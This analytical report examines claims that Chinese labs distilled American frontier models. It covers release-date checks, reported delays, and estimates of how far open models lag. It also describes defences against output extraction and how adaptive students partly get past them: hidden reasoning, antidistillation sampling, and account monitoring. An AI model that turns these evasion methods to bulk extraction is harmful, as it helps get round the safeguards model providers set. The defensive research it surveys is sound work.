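- **Comparing the base model with the finished one.** Web text mostly enters during pretraining. If the base model doesn't resemble Claude and the finished model does, post-training data is a more likely source. This works only if the company has released both, and it isn't conclusive, because post-training can also bring out habits the base model already had.
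- **Comparing hidden reasoning.** Closed models' raw traces rarely appear on the web, so a close match to them would be harder to explain innocently. Only the owner of the closed model can run this test at scale. Common phrases such as "wait" aren't enough, since DeepSeek-V3's base model already used them before RL.
- **Looking for a very recent teacher.** The web needs time to fill up with a new model's answers. A student that resembles a model released a month earlier, but not the previous version, is unlikely to have learned this from web pages.

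Even a strong match would be weak evidence of how much the teacher had improved the student's capabilities. The 2023 imitation study showed that a student can copy a teacher's style without learning what the teacher knows.

### The list of models distilled for R1 and V3

Some of the accusations can be tested by comparing release dates. The American agencies list 12 models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, so it can't have trained either one on models that didn't exist by then.

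But DeepSeek has since released newer versions under the same names. The table shows the first version of R1 or V3 released after each model on the list.

| Model on the agencies' list | Released | Next version of R1 or V3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
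| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The other two entries are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", which aren't names OpenAI used. They probably refer to GPT-4.1 mini and nano, from April 2025, though the first could be GPT-4o mini, from 2024.

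Of the models on the list, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available before DeepSeek launched R1. DeepSeek could have used some of the others for later versions, such as Claude 3.7 or the Gemini previews for R1-0528. Claude Sonnet 4 came out only six days before R1-0528, which was hardly enough time to collect data from it and train on that data.

Later versions of R1 don't explain the whole list of models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 all came out after the middle of 2025, so DeepSeek can't have distilled them in the period the agencies give, whichever version it was training. The agencies also describe R1 as the model released in early 2025, so they don't seem to have had the later versions in mind.

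The agencies probably listed every model DeepSeek had used over a longer period and attached the list to its two best-known models. If so, they got the dates wrong rather than inventing the list. But the list then provides almost no evidence about the original R1, the model that started the argument over how a company with less compute had caught up so quickly.

The advisory has similar problems elsewhere. It includes Gemini 3 Pro among the models that MiniMax used to improve M2, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, about three weeks after M2 came out. A later version, M2.1, could explain the discrepancy. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released under a licence that lets others build on it. It also includes one of Google's image models twice, under its official name and as "Nano Banana".

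### Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3

The agencies also say Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card, the document that accompanies a new model, on 9 June 2026. Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, 37 days later. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who follows open models, thinks the timing makes the claim unlikely.

Fine-tuning itself would not have been the obstacle. If K3 uses 100 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token (an assumption for this calculation), one pass through 4 billion tokens of traces takes:

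6 × (100 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^9) = 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP

At 4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip, that is about 1,700 chip-hours, or between three and four hours on 512 chips. Collection could also have started quickly, as MiniMax showed when it switched to a new Claude model within a day.

Fitting Fable 5's data into the rest of K3's training would have been difficult. Pretraining a model of this size takes months, so Moonshot must have finished most or all of it before Fable 5 came out. Developers usually fine-tune on traces before they start RL, and MiniMax's RL run for M1 took three weeks. To use Fable 5's traces at the usual stage, Moonshot would have had to collect and filter them, fine-tune K3, run the RL and test the result in just over five weeks. A small late addition seems more plausible, such as a final round of fine-tuning or having Fable 5 grade K3's answers during RL.

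Moonshot had a little longer to change the downloadable version of K3. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that the company planned to release the model's weights by 27 July. But K3 had already impressed people by then, so any data added in the extra days can't explain its performance at launch.

Anthropic's report doesn't support the agencies' claim either. The company says only one of the misuse cases it describes involved Fable or its more restricted Mythos models. The only attempt on Fable that it attributes to anyone is Zhipu's, which Zhipu gave up. The vast majority of the customer requests that Moonshot relayed to Claude went to Opus, an older line of models. The agencies may have had other information, but Anthropic has the records of who used Fable 5 and would have had every reason to say if Moonshot was among them.

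On this evidence, Fable 5's outputs could have contributed a little to K3 but are very unlikely to account for most of its ability. Earlier Claude models are a much more plausible source, since Anthropic says Moonshot was already collecting large volumes of Claude's outputs before February.

The activity behind OpenAI's accusation began on 1 July at a low volume and peaked on 24 and 25 July, more than a week after Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have used reasoning extracted during the peak for a later model, but not for the launch version of K3.

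### Whether the outputs caused the gains

An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Florian Brand, a research engineer at the AI company Prime Intellect, said in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (2026) that concerns about distillation are largely overblown because it makes up only a small part of training.

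Brand's argument isn't convincing by itself, because even a very short round of fine-tuning can improve a model a lot, as it did with s1. The agencies say the scale and sophistication of the campaigns indicate that distillation is the core of these companies' work, but a company can collect a lot of data and benefit little from most of it.

Anthropic offers more relevant evidence, saying that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains in agentic work, coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected. This shows that such gains are possible, but their size also depends on the student model, how the developer uses the data and, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), how much compute the developer has for training.

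Measuring how much a rival's outputs contributed to a particular model would require training it twice, once with the outputs and once without. In the study behind *Combatting adversarial distillation*, OpenAI ran a similar comparison for a narrower question, starting each run from the same pretrained student and varying whether the student saw the teacher's exact reasoning traces or only what users normally see. Moonshot or Alibaba could run such a comparison on its own models, but their accusers don't have the training data or the intermediate versions of the models.

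The comparison also depends on what the company would have done instead. A Chinese developer without Claude's outputs could still have trained on traces from its own models or from open-weight ones, and *OpenThoughts* found that stronger models often weren't better teachers. Claude's benefit is therefore the difference between training on its outputs and training on the best available substitute. That difference may be small for mathematics, where good open-weight teachers exist and programs can check the answers. It is probably larger for long agent tasks, where open-weight models are further behind, and Anthropic reports that the companies concentrated on agentic work and coding.

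Both sides also have reasons to exaggerate. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and argues that their reliance on American models strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China. The Chinese companies want customers and investors to credit their own research, and American officials have threatened sanctions over distillation that amounts to theft. Better evidence could come when American companies restrict access to their outputs. If followers depend heavily on those outputs, their progress should slow, most of all in work where they have no other good teacher model.

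## What happens when the leading companies restrict their outputs

A company that doesn't want rivals training on its models' outputs can show customers less of what the models write, make the text harder to learn from, or limit who gets access. These measures also affect customers who have no plans to build a model. OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their safeguards in 2026, and in November Reuters reported that two Chinese developers had slowed down. New American chip rules arrived at almost the same time, so it is hard to say what caused the slowdown.

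### Hiding the reasoning

*The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already hide their models' full reasoning traces or replace them with shorter summaries. In mathematics, this can deny a developer trying to catch up most of what it wants. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student in three ways. One used traces protected by a defence in which the teacher writes a normal trace and then rewrites it to be less useful for training.

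| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 74.9 | 44.2 |
| Rewritten traces | 13.6 | 13.7 |
| Final answers only | 6.1 | 10.4 |

The student model learned little more from the rewritten traces than from answers alone. But Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can also seriously lower the quality of the traces for readers.

Hiding the reasoning protects some skills much better than others. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine defences with a 14B Qwen teacher and a 7B Qwen student. Removing the reasoning cut the student's score on MATH-500 from 67.8% to 31.4% but didn't affect its programming, probably because a finished program already shows most of the steps, while a numerical answer shows none. This is a problem for the leading companies, because Anthropic says the companies it accuses concentrate on coding and agentic work. However, the programming test uses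 short exercises, and hiding the reasoning may matter more in long tasks. Most of the other defences did little. Paraphrasing the teacher's answers barely hurt the student, and planting bad data mainly made its conversation less fluent.

A summary of a model's reasoning reveals more than the answer alone. Allouah and colleagues found that student models still gained some ability when trained on the summaries that commercial models provide. Griot and colleagues' condensed traces preserved most of the benefit of full ones, but they were condensed for teaching, whereas a company can leave whatever it likes out of the summaries it writes for customers.

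Customers can no longer check how a model reached an answer, which matters most when the answer is wrong. Many companies have also stopped returning token probabilities, as Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* This prevents distillation in the original sense, but developers also lose one way to judge how confident a model is.

### Antidistillation sampling

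Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, proposed leaving the trace visible but making it bad to train on. At each position, the teacher usually has several reasonable tokens to choose from. Their method shifts the choice toward tokens that would make a student worse. Each possible token y gets this score:

score(y) = ln P_teacher(y) / τ + λ Δ(y)

Here τ is the sampling temperature, λ sets the strength of the defence, and Δ(y) estimates how much training on y would harm a student model. The software then converts the scores into probabilities in the usual way.

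The company can't know what student a follower will use, so it estimates Δ with a small stand-in called a proxy. It first works out which small change to the proxy's parameters would most increase its loss on a set of problems. It makes a second copy of the proxy with that change, and then compares the two copies at every token:

Δ(y) = [ln P_worse(y) − ln P_proxy(y)] / ε

P_worse is the probability from the damaged copy, and ε is the size of the change. If the damaged copy assigns a token a higher probability than the original does, training a student model on that token should push it in the same bad direction. The company makes the damaged copy once, so each new token needs only two extra passes through a small model.

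Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, τ is 1, and λΔ is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second. The odds in favour of the first fall from 1.5 to 1.5 × e^(−1) = 0.55, so the second becomes more likely, with a probability of 0.64. The same proportional change in odds would raise a token from 0.1% to only about 0.3%. The teacher therefore still rarely picks tokens to which it originally gave very low probabilities, and its answers should stay mostly useful.

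Savani and colleagues used DeepSeek's distilled 7B model as the teacher, a 3B Qwen model as the proxy and a 3B Llama model as the student. The defence worked even though the proxy and the student came from different families. The teacher still solved about 70% of grade-school mathematics problems, but training on its traces left the student worse than before distillation. Raising the temperature, which makes all the teacher's choices more random, had the same effect only once the teacher's accuracy had dropped to 20%.

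But 70% is already a large drop for a teacher that normally solves 87% of problems. Libon and colleagues report that lowering the student's accuracy by roughly 40% means lowering the teacher's by 20%. The traces also become harder to read. In the examples that Savani and colleagues published, a trace from a teacher with 82% accuracy is readable, apart from an arithmetic error and a stray word or two. At 71%, the teacher repeats the word "fiber", writes that it can't help with sales calculations, and then solves the problem correctly. At 28%, much of the trace is gibberish in several languages.

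Later work tries to fix this. Hartman (*Hiding in Plain Sight*, 2026) alters only the sentences that most influence the rest of the trace, so the changes are less noticeable. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, 2026) train a small add-on for the teacher in advance, so no proxy has to run while a customer waits. They report nearly unchanged accuracy and fluency, but assume the follower does ordinary fine-tuning.

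Allouah and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling against an ordinary student model and against one that adapts to the defence. They also tested their own defence, which needs less compute. It blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a small model, favouring text to which both assign high probability.

| Measure | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | Blending |
|---|---|---|---|
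| GSM8K: teacher's accuracy | 87 | 82 | 82 |
| GSM8K: ordinary student | 57 | 34 | 39 |
| GSM8K: student in the stronger test | 57 | 52 | 49 |
| GSM8K: time to generate a response | 1× | 2.9× | 1.6× |
| MATH: teacher's accuracy | 62 | 61 | 60 |
| MATH: ordinary student | 15 | 9 | 9 |
| MATH: student in the stronger test | 15 | 13 | 13 |
| MATH: time to generate a response | 1× | 3.9× | 2.3× |

On GSM8K, the defence lowered the student's score by 23 points in the ordinary test but by only 5 in the stronger one, about as much as it lowered the teacher's. Allouah and colleagues consider even the stronger test's result a lower bound on what a determined follower could recover.

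The extra time would probably shrink with a larger teacher, because the proxy here was almost half the teacher's size. But nobody has published a test on a model near the size of Claude or GPT-6 Astra, so it isn't clear that a small proxy could protect one. Libon and colleagues worry that companies and governments will rely on such defences because they passed a weak test, and will put less effort into better ones.

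### Deciding who gets the outputs

Account checks make it harder to collect outputs in bulk. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend stronger identity verification and closer monitoring of single subscriptions with as much usage as a whole company, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. These checks mean that ordinary customers give up some privacy and go through extra steps to open an account.

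The agencies also suggest that a company give a suspect account shallower reasoning, vary the style of the answers or move the account to a weaker model without saying so. The follower then gets worse data and can't be sure which of its data is bad. A customer suspected by mistake also gets worse answers and doesn't know why.

Companies trying to block accounts that collect training data could easily flag more innocent customers than guilty ones. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a collector, and a detector catches 95% of those accounts but also flags 1% of the others. Out of a million accounts, it flags 950 collectors and 9,990 ordinary customers, so more than nine in ten of the flagged accounts are innocent. These numbers are invented, but the problem is common when a detector looks for something rare. Safety researchers and outside evaluators are especially likely to look suspicious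 because they send many similar prompts. The agencies say companies should tell these researchers and evaluators when a model has changed. Otherwise an evaluator might publish results for the wrong model.

A campaign spread over several companies may look small to each of them, so they would benefit from sharing information. In *Adversarial Distillation*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Remler and Hayum (2026) identify two legal concerns that slow this sharing: antitrust law limits cooperation between competitors, and the Stored Communications Act limits what a provider may disclose about its customers. Amazon also tells customers who use Claude through its cloud service that it doesn't share their prompts or the answers with Anthropic, so Anthropic may not see a campaign that runs there.

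Remler and Hayum want the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to state that companies may share account details and traffic patterns, but not the contents of conversations. They suggest copying a scheme in which internet companies share digital fingerprints of terrorist material. The Frontier Model Forum has begun to pass information between its members, but xAI hadn't joined when Remler and Hayum wrote in June. Sharing means more companies learn about each customer, and one company's mistake could get a customer blocked by all of them.

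The most reliable defence is not to sell the model widely, because followers can't train on outputs they can't get. Anthropic already restricts its Mythos models more tightly than Fable. This option also has the largest downsides, since the company gives up sales and most people can't use its best model. The protection is still incomplete, because followers can train on the outputs of older models that remain on sale, and in the *OpenThoughts* experiments the strongest model often wasn't the best teacher. Remler and Hayum add that once one Chinese developer has learned from American outputs, others can learn from that developer's models instead.

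### What the law can do

A developer that trains on a competitor's outputs often breaks the terms of use, but the competitor can enforce those terms only if a court has power over the developer. In December 2024, Microsoft sued the operators of a service that resold stolen access to OpenAI's models, and the defendants it named were in Hong Kong, Vietnam, Iran and the United Kingdom. Remler and Hayum think that using false credentials to get access may also amount to wire fraud or illegal computer access under American law, but these offenses would not cover training a model on the outputs.

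Copyright offers less help. American law requires a human author, so text that a model wrote by itself generally has no protection. Even where copyright applies, it covers the wording of a text, while a student model mostly benefits from the method of reasoning.

In July 2026, the US government also threatened to use the Entity List, a Commerce Department list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods. Remler and Hayum explain that the department doesn't currently count cloud computing or API access to a model as controlled items. Listing a Chinese developer might therefore not stop an American company from selling it a model's answers. The punishment for copying outputs would mostly be that the developer would find it harder to get chips.

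Two bills would change this. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April. The bill would require the State Department to publish a list of companies that extract capabilities from American models, require officials to decide whether each belongs on the Entity List, and authorise financial sanctions. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department power over remote access, including access to models. Remler and Hayum also propose an emergency order that would let the president ban such services sooner.

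The government's main new measure in the autumn dealt with chips instead. Washington also added companies to a sanctions list, but cash.ch's *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück* links this to tighter controls on technology exports, not to distillation.

### The delays at Moonshot and Z.ai

The best evidence that safeguards have slowed followers is a Reuters report from late November, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Two people told Reuters that Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, that month. One of them said that better safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay. A person familiar with Moonshot said safeguards had slowed that company too. As training data from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models became harder to get, Moonshot had begun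 distilling from Google's and Meta's models, whose latest releases had made them attractive sources.

The American rule on overseas computing took effect on 19 November. Data centres outside the US now need a licence to provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Operators that were already doing so have until 17 February 2027 to get one. Reuters' sources said the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, but it expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Kimi K4 might then not appear until mid-2027.

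Z.ai is the stronger case for safeguards having an effect. A model due in November should have been nearly finished when the rule took effect, so the rule can't explain much of the missed date. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* attributes the delay to reduced chip access, citing Reuters, but Reuters' source blamed the new rule only for the further delay. Still, chips were scarce in China long before November, and GLM-5.5 has four times the parameters of the model behind GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in the meantime. Projects of that size often run late for ordinary engineering reasons.

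Moonshot had no visible delay yet. It released K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so on its usual schedule the next major model wasn't due until January 2027. It had also released an update, Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot's predicted year-long gap depends on it losing access to chips rather than to teacher models.

All of this comes from a few unnamed people, and the claims about safeguards come from only one person for each company. Neither company had responded when Reuters published. Moonshot has said that K3's performance came from changes to its architecture. If so, losing access to Claude should have made little difference, so the source's account is hard to reconcile with the company's.

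The safeguards had not closed off American models altogether, either. The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reports that DeepSeek and Moonshot drew on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in early September as its most powerful model. Moonshot may have collected what it wanted from Astra before access tightened, or it may still have been getting some data with more difficulty. Either would fit with the account of Reuters' source, who said that collection had become more difficult but did not say it had stopped.

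Moonshot turned to Google and Meta to replace the outputs it could no longer easily get from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that it valued those outputs. The switch also limits what OpenAI and Anthropic can achieve by restricting access on their own. If Google's and Meta's models are nearly as good at the relevant tasks, Moonshot may lose little beyond the time it takes to collect and filter new data.

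### Separating safeguards from chips

The two explanations predict different things:

| Evidence | If safeguards are the main cause | If chips are the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies slow down | Those that relied most on American outputs | Those that rent the most computing abroad |
| When they slow down | Before the chip rule affects their suppliers | Mostly after February 2027 |
| Where projects get stuck | Preparing data for post-training | Pretraining and long RL runs |
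| Which skills fall behind | Those with no good substitute teacher | Most skills, especially those that need a lot of RL |

The first comparison is the most promising because Moonshot rents much of its computing overseas, while Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre with Chinese chips (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*). If Z.ai slows as much as Moonshot, the overseas rule is unlikely to be the main reason. But moving to Chinese chips can itself cause delays, and two companies are a very small sample. Adding a developer that has plenty of computing and makes little use of American outputs would help.

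Comparing skills is of limited use for separating the effects of safeguards from those of a chip shortage. Safeguards should hurt followers most on long agent tasks, where open-weight teachers are weakest. A chip shortage would also hurt them there, because training on those tasks takes a lot of RL.

OpenAI and Anthropic could supply some of the missing evidence by publishing how much suspected collection of their outputs they see each month. Outsiders could then check whether it fell before the Chinese developers slowed down. A large fall wouldn't prove that safeguards caused the slowdown, but if there was no large fall, safeguards probably weren't the cause.

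An experiment would be better still, but at the scale of a leading model it would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Remler and Hayum. A smaller version could use four runs from one base model, one for each combination of having or lacking the leader's outputs and having a full or reduced compute budget for post-training. The runs would also show whether each restriction makes the other more damaging, which seems likely. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, 750 chips can do about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, a little over half of what Epoch AI estimates for R1. That is far too little to pretrain a 3-trillion-parameter model in a reasonable time, but ample for fine-tuning one on traces. A follower held below the threshold would therefore have more reason than before to want a stronger model's outputs, and losing access to them would do it more harm.

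## How many months of lead these routes remove

If compute alone mattered, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about 17 months behind. Most measurements put the lag at four to ten months. Distillation and published recipes explain some of the difference, but so do measurement errors and followers' other advantages.

### How far behind followers are

Nearly all published estimates measure how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's current best. The compute formula estimates how long the follower will take to match the leader's current best. The two lags are equal if both companies progress at the same steady rate. After a sudden jump by the leader, the compute formula gives a longer lag.

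Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models on its Capabilities Index (ECI) from January to late May 2026. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date when the leading model was not clearly better. Open-weight models lagged by four months on average.

This method favors open-weight models. Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on resampled benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open-weight model's actual score must be higher, the average lag rises to six months. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points take about seven months, so four months is at the low end of what these data support.

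Epoch AI's comparison of Chinese and American models counts a Chinese model as having caught up when it comes within one point of the American one. Since 2023, the lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Epoch AI noted that no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3 by December 2025, when the data end.

Chinese developers have since passed o3. In Epoch AI's scores from May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has 151.6 points, GPT-5 has 150.0 and o3 has 147.3. The first model clearly ahead of Kimi K2.6 is Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, with 153.5. Kimi K2.6 was about five months behind when it came out on 20 April, and six months behind by the end of May. A follower's lag grows every day until it releases something better, so estimates made just after a launch give the smallest lag.

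The measured lag depends more on the choice of tests than on the date. *How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks. For each one, it recorded when a closed model first passed each score threshold (usually set at 5% intervals) and how much later an open-weight model did. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. Both lags were shortest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and have grown since.

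Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably more accurate, but they may still overstate the lag. Testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a faulty setup can lower the scores. OpenAI also had access to part of one private mathematics benchmark, which could have helped closed models. All the benchmarks that the analysis classes as reasoning tests are private, so some of the difference between public and private results could come from the skill being tested rather than the secrecy of the questions.

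Government testers have found similar lags in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. In a 32-step simulated attack, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI's unpublished tests had found lags of six to ten months for most of 2025.

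AISI has fewer tests like the attack simulation, so it considers that result weaker evidence. It also warns that the narrower lag doesn't predict how soon open-weight models will match the large jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

CAISI, the American testing centre, estimated from nine tests that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. CAISI later judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but was significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

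The estimates had changed little by autumn. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in September on questions about photographs of furniture assembly, and a lag of six to seven months in October for GLM-5.3 on hacking.

| Comparison | Date | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models, ECI | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
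| Open-weight and closed models, public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 |
| Open-weight and closed models, private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's nine tests | April 2026 | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, AISI's hacking tests | July 2026 | 4–7 |
| Open-weight and closed models, furniture assembly | September 2026 | 7 |
| GLM-5.3, Epoch AI's hacking index | October 2026 | 6–7 |

### Claims of a smaller or larger gap

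Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says the gap in benchmark scores between the best American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". But when two models both score about 90% on a test, as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did on GPQA Diamond, the scores can't show whether one is months ahead.

An index published by the research company Artificial Analysis also gives short lags. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used it to find that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. In July, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), a personal newsletter post, put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind on the same index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary ECI score. The difference may be because Chinese developers have concentrated on agent tasks and short programming problems, which make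 up 58% of Artificial Analysis's index.

In November, Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. The article starts from a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind. It then says the gap will reach "an estimated nine months" if safeguards against distillation slow Chinese developers further. It doesn't say who made the nine-month estimate. It also presents Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months as a gap in general intelligence, though Epoch AI measured only hacking.

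The article also cites Artificial Analysis's index, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47, a gap of 18 points. In June, the leading closed model was nine points ahead of GLM-5.2. The gap has probably widened, but Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

### From months to a compute multiplier

The compute multiplier, m, is the factor by which a follower's shortcuts cut the compute it needs for a given capability. A follower with K/R of compute and a multiplier of m does as well as one with mK/R and no shortcuts. Putting this into the basic formula gives:

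lead in years = ln(R/m) / ln(g)

Suppose the leading developer has 10 times the compute of a follower (R = 10), and the follower's compute grows fivefold each year (g = 5). Without shortcuts, the lead is ln(10) / ln(5) = 1.43 years, or about 17 months. If shortcuts cut the compute the follower needs to a third (m = 3), the lead falls to ln(10/3) / ln(5) = 0.75 years, or about nine months. The shortcuts would therefore remove about eight months of the lead.

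The formula can also be solved for m. If the lag is t years, then m = R / g^t. The next table uses R = 10 and the growth rates for compute alone (g = 5) and for compute combined with shared progress in methods (g = 15).

| Measured lag | m if g = 5 | m if g = 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| 6 months | 4.5 | 2.6 |
| 7 months | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| 8 months | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 10 months | 2.6 | 1.0 |

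Lags of four to seven months imply a multiplier of 3.9 to 5.8 in the first case and 2.1 to 4.1 in the second. The second range is lower because that case counts the spread of general improvements in methods under g instead of m. Some of those improvements reach followers through published recipes, so the lower range doesn't mean that followers depend less on the leader.

Using private benchmarks changes the estimate considerably. A lag of ten months with g = 15 implies a multiplier of about 1, which would mean the follower has no special advantage. If tuning for public benchmarks accounts for much of followers' scores on them, the multiplier estimated from those scores is too high.

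The multiplier is also proportional to R. If the leader has 20 times the follower's compute instead of ten, every figure in the table doubles. R = 10 comes from company spending, and individual models can give very different ratios. Epoch AI's data can be used to compare models that have nearly the same ECI score, which avoids having to assume a value for R:

- DeepSeek's May 2025 version of R1 scored 142.2 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142.0. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek used an eighth of the training compute and released its model three months later. General progress in methods would save a factor of about 1.3 in three months, which leaves a multiplier of about 6.
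- Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 and xAI's Grok 4 scored 147.4. Moonshot used about 1/86 of the compute and released its model almost seven months later. The same correction leaves a multiplier of nearly 50.

Epoch AI suspects that xAI used its compute inefficiently, so the second comparison reflects xAI's use of compute more than Moonshot's shortcuts. Epoch AI's compute figure for Grok 4 is also speculative. Both comparisons leave out compute used for experiments.

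### What the multiplier includes

Several things besides distillation can raise m. A follower may also start from another company's open-weight model, copy a published RL method, or skip experiments because the leader has shown which approach works. It may have made its own discoveries or used its chips more efficiently. The leader may also spend a growing share of its compute on serving customers, which leaves less of its compute advantage for training.

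Factors unrelated to efficiency also affect the measured lag. It shrinks if a follower tunes its models to the benchmarks, or if a leader spends longer on safety testing before a release or withholds its best model. An error in R or g also changes m. Even a perfect measurement of the lag would therefore not show how much distillation had contributed.

The formula converts any reduction in the compute a follower needs into months of lead removed. A shortcut that halves that compute removes about five months at g = 5 and about three at g = 15, whatever the size of R.

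### Direct estimates for distillation

Another approach is to estimate distillation's effect from experiments and finished models. Epoch AI did this in April 2026 and guessed that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold. It based this guess on three pieces of evidence, all of which it called weak.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into a set of Qwen models, and Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining ordinary models would need to match their scores. By this estimate, distillation replaced several times the Qwen models' pretraining compute on GPQA Diamond's science questions and more than a hundred times on the MATH problems. Such a wide range suggests that distillation mostly helps with particular skills, so neither figure applies to a model's general ability.

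Olmo 3 outperformed comparable open models after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on the token savings from distillation.

Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, judging by how fast they run. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time. But GPT-5 mini scores 4.4 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is nearly four months of progress at the frontier, and the smaller models do worse on tests of factual knowledge.

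These three results measure different savings, and none shows how much less compute a company would need for its whole development programme. Olmo 3 used fewer training tokens, the mini models had fewer parameters, and DeepSeek's student models needed no new pretraining.

If distillation cuts the compute needed to a third, it would account for most of the multiplier implied by lags of four to seven months at g = 5. The other routes would need to supply only a factor of 1.3 to 1.9. At g = 15, a seven-month lag implies a total multiplier of 2.1, which is less than the factor of 3 attributed to distillation alone. In that case, either Epoch AI's estimate is too high or improvements in methods don't reach followers as quickly as the calculation assumes.

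### Main reason or one factor among several

An American official told Reuters that distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. The multiplier gives a rough way to quantify that claim. If followers are six months behind instead of 17, they have made up 11 months. To be the main reason, distillation must account for more than half of those months, which means cutting the compute needed by a factor of at least 2.1.

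Epoch AI's several-fold estimate would meet that condition, but it compares models that had a strong teacher with models that had none. The official's claim depends on how much American teachers add over the available substitutes, which Epoch AI didn't estimate.

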